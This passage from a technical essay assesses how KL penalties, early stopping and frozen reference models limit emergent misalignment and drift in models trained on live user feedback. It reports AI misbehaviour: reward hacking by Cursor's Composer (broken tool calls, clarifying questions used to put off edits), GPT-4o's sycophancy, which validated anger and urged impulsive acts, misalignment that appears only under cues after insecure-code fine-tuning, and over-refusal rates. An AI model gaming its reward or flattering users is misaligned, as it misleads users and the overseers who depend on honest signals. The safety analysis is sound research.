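An anchor on ordinary prompts can also hide misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with harmless conversations. Even when 90 percent of the mixture was insecure code, fewer than 0.4 percent of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. When they asked the same questions but told the model to write its answer as a Python string, a format resembling the training data, that share rose to 25 percent. A model trained on only 20 percent insecure code gave misaligned answers to these modified questions 22 percent of the time.

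The cue can be a subject as well as a format. In another experiment, 20 percent of the training data were fish recipes with poisonous ingredients, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The resulting model never gave a misaligned answer to a user who was bored on a road trip, but it gave one 8.7 percent of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip. Models trained on insecure code still misbehaved when the prompt contained code-related cues, even after safety training on 10,000 harmless examples. GPT-4.1 trained on the "educational" control was also misaligned when test prompts resembled its training prompts.

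The low misalignment rates that Kaczér and colleagues report for interleaving may partly reflect the questions they asked. The same could be true of their results for the KL penalty, which Dubiński and colleagues did not test. Live data makes misleadingly low rates more likely, because bad feedback usually arrives mixed with much more good feedback. Before relying on a KL penalty, a developer should test the model on ordinary questions that include formats and subjects from recent user traffic.

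### A penalty that tightens when training looks unsafe

A fixed λ has to serve for harmless and harmful data alike. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, let it vary with a safety signal s between 0 and 1. The loss for each batch is

L = (1 − β) · L_new + β · KL(π ‖ π₀), with β = β_min + (β_max − β_min) · s.

For example, if β_min is 0.1 and β_max is 0.9, the KL term has a ninth of the weight of the new data on a batch that looks safe and nine times its weight on one that looks dangerous. The trainer can smooth s over recent batches to avoid sudden jumps.

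The signal comes from either a simple classifier or another language model. The classifier reads the reference model's activations at the end of the prompt and predicts whether the answer will be harmful. It ranks a harmful prompt above a harmless one more than 90 percent of the time. The other language model reads the generated answers and scores their harmfulness from 1 to 5.

Goel and colleagues fine-tuned five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on 300 harmful examples for 20 passes. On average, the models complied with about 4 percent of harmful requests before training and 97 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. With the adaptive penalty they complied with 5 percent, compared with 9 percent under constrained SFT, the next best defence, and at least 59 percent under three others. Goel and colleagues report that the penalty also works when harmful examples make up as little as 1 percent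 of the data, with competitive performance on instruction following and school mathematics.

When every example is harmful, though, s should stay high throughout, and the method becomes little more than a strong fixed penalty, so the mixed datasets are a better test of adaptation. These experiments also measured compliance with harmful requests, which is a different failure from emergent misalignment. In the insecure-code data, the request for a Python function is innocent, so a classifier given only the prompt would probably rate it safe and loosen the penalty. The judge is also given the answer, but it could easily miss a subtle security hole, and Kaczér's group used advice data that had been filtered to keep subtle examples.

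Goel and colleagues prove, under simplified assumptions, that an imperfect signal makes the result worse by at most an amount proportional to its average error. Like an average KL budget, a bound based on average error gives only a weak guarantee for rare, serious cases.

### Stopping early instead

Schreiber and Goldstein propose stopping training once the model has learned the task, without adding any penalty. They saved checkpoints every few steps during runs of about 40 steps on insecure code, and compared each with a model trained for as long on secure code. They tested the models on 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. They counted a checkpoint as safe if it showed no statistically significant increase in misalignment over the secure-code model.

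Seven runs on open models became misaligned. In five of them, the last safe checkpoint had already learned at least 90 percent of the task, and in the other two it had learned 75 and 87 percent. One run of DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model, began to become misaligned only after step 8, when it had already learned 93 percent of the task. OpenAI's service does not give access to intermediate checkpoints, so the GPT-4o experiment instead used a learning rate of 3 percent of the default, which removed 76.5 percent of the misalignment and kept 97.7 percent of the task performance.

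Early stopping failed on medical data. Misalignment appeared when the models had learned only about 39 percent of the task on average, and none could learn 90 percent of it without becoming misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that reckless medical advice is too close in meaning to their test questions about harm. Similarly, a weak KL penalty separated broad from narrow misalignment on code but not on legal advice. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that, on risky financial advice, no learning-rate schedule produced a clearly better-behaved model at a given training loss.

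Early stopping takes less compute than a penalty and doesn't interfere with learning useful tasks before the stopping point. It is less suited to a model that learns continuously, because the stream of data has no natural end. A developer could stop training on one kind of feedback when its benefits level off, but would need to test for misalignment at every checkpoint to know when to stop. Finding no statistically significant misalignment is also a weak standard for rare behaviour, because a response that occurs once in 10,000 times will usually not appear in the 720 completions sampled per model. Under adversarial prompts, one early-stopped model, Qwen3-235B, behaved much like the fully trained version.

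### From supervised fine-tuning to online reinforcement learning

Almost all of this evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning, in which the trainer supplies the answers, so it does not show how well a KL penalty would contain emergent misalignment during online reinforcement learning. Emergent misalignment can also arise in reinforcement learning. Li, Dai and colleagues cite work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which it followed from reward hacking.

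Online reinforcement learning could be safer than supervised training, which pushes hardest on answers to which the model assigns low probability and so can teach it a habit it never had. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the model already produces, and a vetted model may seldom write insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues found some support for this in supervised experiments with a training prompt that excused the bad behaviour. Cue-dependent misalignment tended to be lower when the training answers came from the model itself, though it did not disappear.

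The penalty strength does not transfer from supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning either. In supervised fine-tuning, λ weighs the KL divergence against the log-probability of the training answers. In reinforcement learning, β weighs it against a reward whose scale the developer chooses, so the success of λ = 0.1 is little guide to which β would work. Kaczér and colleagues ran one reinforcement learning experiment, but it measured only how well a 3-billion-parameter model learned school mathematics. Accuracy rose from 66 to 91 percent without a penalty, to 88 percent with β = 0.1 and to 78 percent with β = 0.3. With β = 1 it fell to 61 percent, and the average reward fell too. The exact optimum of the penalized objective never has a lower average reward than the reference, so this drop must come from the training procedure or from noise in the test.

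Another large unknown is whether KL penalties keep working over longer training. These experiments lasted for a few thousand examples, whereas a deployed model might learn for months. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) tested a different penalty, on a fixed set of internal features linked to misalignment, and reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95 percent. But the misalignment came back under prolonged fine-tuning, apparently through features and layers that the penalty did not cover.

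## Models that learn from live users

A few companies already train their models on feedback from real users. They have described some of the resulting errors but published much less about how far they let each new version move from a tested one.

### Rewards from what users do

Cursor trains its coding model Composer on users' reactions because real users are hard to simulate. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that a simulated computer can closely resemble a real one, but simulating the user introduces errors.

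Cursor starts each training cycle with billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current checkpoint. It converts the users' reactions into rewards, updates all the weights and runs the new checkpoint through its evaluation suites. If it finds no significant regression, it deploys the checkpoint. Because a cycle takes only about five hours, nearly all the training data comes from the model being trained or one very close to it. Jackson and colleagues expect older data to increase the risk of over-optimization.

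Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with A/B tests, which give different groups of users different versions of a product. The rate at which edits stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28 percent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent, and response delay fell by 10.3 percent. Jackson and colleagues do not list Cursor's reward signals. If these include the first two measures, as Daily Dose of Data Science reports, the tests show that training raised part of the proxy reward with real users. Either way, they don't show that the code improved in ways users don't notice, such as security.

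The evaluation suites are meant to catch versions that are worse than their predecessor. If Cursor compares each checkpoint only with the one before it, small losses can accumulate. A loss of 0.2 points on a benchmark is hard to tell from noise, but with an update every five hours, 144 such losses over 30 days would add up to about 29 points. Jackson and colleagues do not say whether they also compare new checkpoints with a much older release.

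Cursor describes two reward hacks. In one, Composer learned to produce broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Composer acts by making tool calls, such as a request to read a file or run a command, and Cursor originally discarded examples with an invalid call. Training therefore lowered the probability of valid attempts that failed but never that of broken calls, so broken calls could gain some of the lost probability. Cursor fixed this by counting them as negative examples.

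In the other hack, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it had not written. Some questions are useful, but because of a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to ask never reversed, and the share of responses with edits would have kept falling steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilize the behaviour.

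A model can learn to exploit its reward without diverging far from a tested version. If the tested version asks a clarifying question in 10 percent of its responses and a later version does so in 50 percent, the KL divergence between them can be as low as 0.51 nats. A KL penalty would slow this change but leave the faulty incentive in place, whereas correcting the reward would remove it.

Jackson and colleagues do not mention a KL penalty, KL budget or reference policy, so their results are not evidence for or against anchoring. They argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with when the users are real, because people with work to do complain, and each hack then serves as a bug report. That is true of hacks that frustrate users or change a monitored rate, as both of these did, but not of hacks that users like. They also write that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising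 it improves the model by definition. A brake is needed for when the reward does not capture what users want.

### A reference that follows the model

Meta has published the training objective of a chat model that it improved repeatedly using user traffic. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) covers 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta deployed the last eight between August 2024 and spring 2025, three to six weeks apart.

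Nie and colleagues aim to increase engagement, which they measure in two ways. Breadth is the average share of periods in the test week in which a user engages at all. Depth is the average amount of engagement among users who engage. Neither measure can train a model directly, so the reward comes mainly from a preference model fitted to trained annotators' choices between replies.

Training starts from Llama 3.1 70B, with supervised fine-tuning followed by a small amount of preference training. Reinforcement learning then maximizes

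J_GRPO − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where J_GRPO is the usual GRPO objective, with the size of each update limited. The reference π_ref is an exponential moving average of the initial and intermediate checkpoints. In its standard form, such an average changes after each checkpoint by the rule

θ_ref ← α · θ_ref + (1 − α) · θ,

where θ stands for the current weights and α is a number a little below 1. Nie and colleagues give no values for α or β.

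When the reference is an exponential moving average of the model's weights, the original checkpoint's share of it after k updates is αᵏ, where α is the decay rate. With α = 0.9, that share is 35 percent after 10 updates and 0.5 percent after 50. If the weights move at a steady rate, the reference lags them by about nine updates. The average can steady a training run, but like other moving references it does not limit total drift, and it soon consists mostly of checkpoints that nobody has reviewed.

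The description suggests that every version starts again from Llama 3.1. If so, its weights do not inherit the previous version's changes. Drift can still carry over from one version to the next through the training data, because much of that data is highly rated replies by recent models to recent conversations.

The table shows each deployed version's results in a seven-day A/B test against the model then in production. The win rate is how often a preference model favours the new version's reply over the old one's. Nie and colleagues computed it separately on prompts from internal testers and from users.

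| Version | Win rate, internal prompts | Win rate, user prompts | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 49.7% | 52.2% | −0.4% | +3.5% |
| 9 | 59.4% | 53.6% | +1.7% | +1.4% |
| 10 | 65.8% | 63.7% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 63.7% | 66.5% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 43.7% | 70.7% | +0.1% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 57.3% | 58.8% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 57.3% | 68.1% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
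| 15 | 50.3% | 55.7% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

By Nie and colleagues' own figures, six of the eight versions gained on both measures, though they report seven. Seven versions gained on each measure, but not the same seven. For four of the six, both gains were statistically significant.

Version 12 is a clear case of overoptimization in a deployed product. It had the highest win rate of all on user prompts, but users engaged with it no more often than before, and less deeply. The KL term did not prevent this. Without the value of β, nobody outside Meta can tell whether the penalty was too weak or the moving reference caused the failure. Nie and colleagues responded with a rule that win rates should stay below 65 percent, and ideally near 60, which is a form of early stopping based on the proxy reward.

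Later versions reportedly followed the rule, but version 14 exceeded the limit, with a win rate of 68.1 percent on user prompts, and had the largest gain in breadth. Version 11 had also exceeded the limit and done well. Unlike both, version 12 won on user prompts but lost on internal ones. Disagreement between two reward measures therefore looks like a better warning than a high score on one, though a single failure is weak evidence for either.

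The preference models also went out of date quickly. A model trained on comparisons up to September 2024 was 50 to 51 percent accurate at predicting annotators' choices in live chats from the next three months, about the same as chance. Retraining on each new batch raised accuracy on that batch to between 63 and 67 percent. A model that learns for months against a fixed reward model could therefore be optimizing a score that no longer predicts what people prefer.

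Nie and colleagues also tried training on users' reactions, including thumbs-up ratings and whether the user replied within ten minutes. They decided not to use these as direct rewards in reinforcement learning. Users often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question but did give one to the final answer, so the fitted model preferred long answers over clarifying questions. Composer's faulty reward had the opposite bias. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. Meta used the signals only to help choose which replies to include in the supervised training data.

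In another experiment, Nie and colleagues found a source of drift outside the reward. They removed all emojis from replies before the preference model scored them, so emojis could not earn reward, but the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They conclude that the policy copies and amplifies the style of earlier turns in the conversation. A KL penalty would probably do little to prevent this, because it compares the policy with the reference on the same conversation, and the reference is likely to copy the earlier turns too.

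The evidence on safety is limited. In mildly adversarial chats with internal testers, replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6 percent in version 2 to 5.8 percent in version 8. Refusals of acceptable requests also became rarer. On user prompts, they fell from 48.8 percent in version 9 to 20.4 percent in version 15 according to the detailed results, but from over 20 percent to under 5 percent according to the main text.

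Nie and colleagues do not report how often their models gave harmful replies. Each model had to pass automated safety evaluations and red-teaming before release, and classifiers block unsafe prompts and replies during use. But a model can refuse fewer acceptable requests either because it better distinguishes them from harmful ones or because it refuses fewer requests of every kind. Readers cannot tell which happened without knowing how often the models comply with harmful requests. Average engagement would not reveal harm to a few users either. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, the vulnerable users who received harmful encouragement rated it highly.

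### When the test shares the reward's error

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in detail a failure in a much more widely used product. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, made ChatGPT flatter its users and also validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act impulsively.

OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Changing the weights on reward signals can reverse which reply training favours. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank reply 1 point above a flattering one, and the ratings score the flattering reply 1.5 points above the frank one. With weights of 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.2 on the ratings, the frank reply leads by 0.5. With equal weights, the flattering reply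 leads by 0.25. Under the closed form with β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the frank reply by about 150 in the first case and the odds of the flattering reply by about 12 in the second.

OpenAI does not disclose whether it used a KL penalty or, if it did, how strong the penalty was and which model served as the reference. It is therefore unclear whether a penalty failed to prevent the episode or none was used.

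The review before release had several parts, and most of them gave good results:

- Offline evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, but none that could affect the launch measured sycophancy.
- The safety evaluations that could block a launch focused mostly on harm by malicious users.
- In the A/B test, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but sycophancy was not on their list of things to check, and some were more concerned about changes in tone.

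OpenAI launched the update because of the users' response and later called that the wrong decision. Its A/B tests look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures. When the same ratings also serve as a reward, an error in them raises both the reward and the test result. Composer's A/B test would have the same weakness if its measures also serve as rewards, which Cursor's post does not specify. A developer can reduce the problem by including measures that training does not optimize, such as the expert testers' impressions of OpenAI's update.

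OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and completed it on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In this case, OpenAI stopped the drift because it had a saved checkpoint and was willing to return to it. Its rollback began four days after the rollout did. A model updated every five hours would have received about 19 updates in that time, and restoring the previous version would undo only the last one. A developer of a continuously trained model therefore needs to keep an older, vetted checkpoint ready for use.

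Since then, OpenAI has promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy evaluations and, in some cases, an opt-in test phase before release.

### Users' replies as a training target

A user's next message often contains more information than a rating. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) describes a way to train a model on these messages without a reward model. Suppose a user asks whether water is wet and requests a YES or NO answer, the model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that the answer should have been one word. If the model had seen the complaint in advance, it would have given the extra words a lower probability.

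The method uses that difference as its training signal. For a conversation x, a reply y and the user's next message o, it minimizes

L = Σ KL( π(·|x, y_<i) ‖ π̄(·|x, o, y_<i) ),

where the sum runs over the positions i in the reply and y_<i is the part of the reply before position i. The teacher π̄ is the same model with the user's next message added to its prompt, and it counts as fixed during each update. In practice, the trainer raises or lowers the probability of each token in the reply according to the log ratio of the teacher's probability to the model's own. If the next message is about something else, the two probabilities are nearly equal, and the update is close to zero.

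In the method Kleine Buening and colleagues describe, KL divergence is part of the learning signal rather than a brake on learning. The teacher is built from the current model, so it changes with every update, and they describe no fixed reference policy.

Four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters were trained on about 14,000 real conversations, containing about 50,000 replies that were followed by another user message. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model improved on every benchmark in the main comparison, including a rise from 83.9 to 85.0 percent on following precise instructions. A 4-billion-parameter model improved much more on general helpfulness but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 percent on difficult mathematics and coding prompts. The replies came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, not from the models being trained, so this part of the work did not involve learning from live use.

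The method adapts quickly when it does learn online. In a second set of experiments, simulated users preferred certain styles, such as short and casual answers. After 50 exchanges with one such user (about three updates of 16 exchanges each), the simulated judge preferred the trained model's replies to the original's more than 85 percent of the time. When the researchers reversed the user's preferences after 250 exchanges, the model soon reversed its style.

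Kleine Buening and colleagues did not test safety. They warn that follow-up messages could reward evasive or policy-violating replies, that users could deliberately steer a model toward unsafe behaviour, and that the method cannot distinguish such messages from ordinary ones. Transformer makes a similar point about online learning, that bad actors could easily make a model racist if it updated on all feedback. Style is probably easier to change than a refusal, so three updates may not be enough to undo safety training, but the experiments do not settle this.

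A fixed anchor would be easy to add. If the loss also includes β · KL(π ‖ π₀), the best policy is proportional to

π̄^(1/(1+β)) · π₀^(β/(1+β)),

a weighted geometric average of the teacher and the vetted model. Suppose the vetted model gives a harmful reply once in a million times, and that the users' messages always make the teacher's odds of that reply ten times the current model's. Without the anchor, if the model matches the teacher after every update, the harmful reply reaches even odds after six updates. With β = 1, its odds never rise above ten in a million, because each update pulls the policy back toward the same fixed point. Kleine Buening and colleagues did not try this, and the anchor would slow useful learning equally.

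Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, update the teacher less often. Their model writes down lessons from its recent attempts at a task. The teacher, a frozen copy of the model, receives these lessons in its prompt, and training moves the model toward the teacher's output probabilities. According to their pseudocode, the teacher is updated at the start of each round, so the distance from the first model can still grow with the number of rounds. They tested the method on two text-based puzzle games, where success rates rose over successive rounds. This setting is much easier than learning from live users, whose opinions could mislead the model.

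### A frozen model with a growing memory

In *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) leave the weights unchanged after release. Their agent stores its past experience in a memory and uses it to adjust its choices when it acts. Each memory entry holds a description of the situation, the action taken and a return, the total of the rewards that followed, with later ones counting less. Another language model assigns these rewards by scoring every step of each finished episode.

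When the agent faces a new situation, the software retrieves similar ones from the memory. It estimates the advantage A of each possible action, meaning the average return of that action minus the average return of all the retrieved entries. It then adjusts the action's logit z, the score that a softmax converts into a probability:

z′ = z + β · A.

Li and colleagues prove that this is the exact optimum of the KL-penalized objective with the frozen model as the reference. The closed form is the same as before, except that their β is the inverse of the penalty coefficient, so a larger β means a weaker penalty. For example, an agent looking for customer reviews on a shop's administration site gave "Catalog" a logit of 0.90 and "Marketing" 0.70. The reviews are under "Marketing", and experience changed the logits to 0.40 for "Catalog" and 1.40 for "Marketing". If these were the only two options,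 the probability of choosing "Marketing" would have risen from 45 to 73 percent.

Li and colleagues tested the agent on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites, repeating each task five times in a row. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the frozen model, the success rate on the last attempt was 51.4 percent, compared with 36.3 percent for the same model without learning. The best competing method that also did not change the weights reached 43.0 percent. They put the cost at about $290, compared with about $9,900 for a method that trains the weights. The experiments measured task success, game scores and cost, but not safety.

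The design has strengths as a brake. Every decision starts from the frozen model, so drift does not accumulate in the weights, and erasing the memory restores the original behaviour at once. The software also divides each advantage by the largest one in the current situation, so all of them stay between −1 and 1 and multiplying all the rewards by ten would make no difference. As a result, no action can become more than exp(2β) times as likely as under the reference, or about 7.4 times with β = 1.

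However, that scaling can let noise move the policy as much as strong evidence does, because dividing by the largest advantage turns even a tiny difference between two actions in the memory into a full-sized one. The limit also applies only to single decisions, so the probability of a sequence of ten can still change by a factor of almost 500 million.

The way the agent lists its options leaves a more serious gap in the anchor. The frozen model proposes a few actions, and the software adds any others it finds in similar situations in the memory, each with a starting logit of 0. If the model's own two proposals have logits of 0.95 and 0.80, an added action starts with a probability of 17 percent before any advantage is applied, even if the frozen model would take it only once in a million times. For these actions, the reference in the formula is no longer the vetted policy. The reviewing model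 could also give a harmful shortcut a high score, and the software would then offer that shortcut in every similar situation. A developer could close this gap by computing the frozen model's probability of taking each remembered action and basing the starting logit on it.
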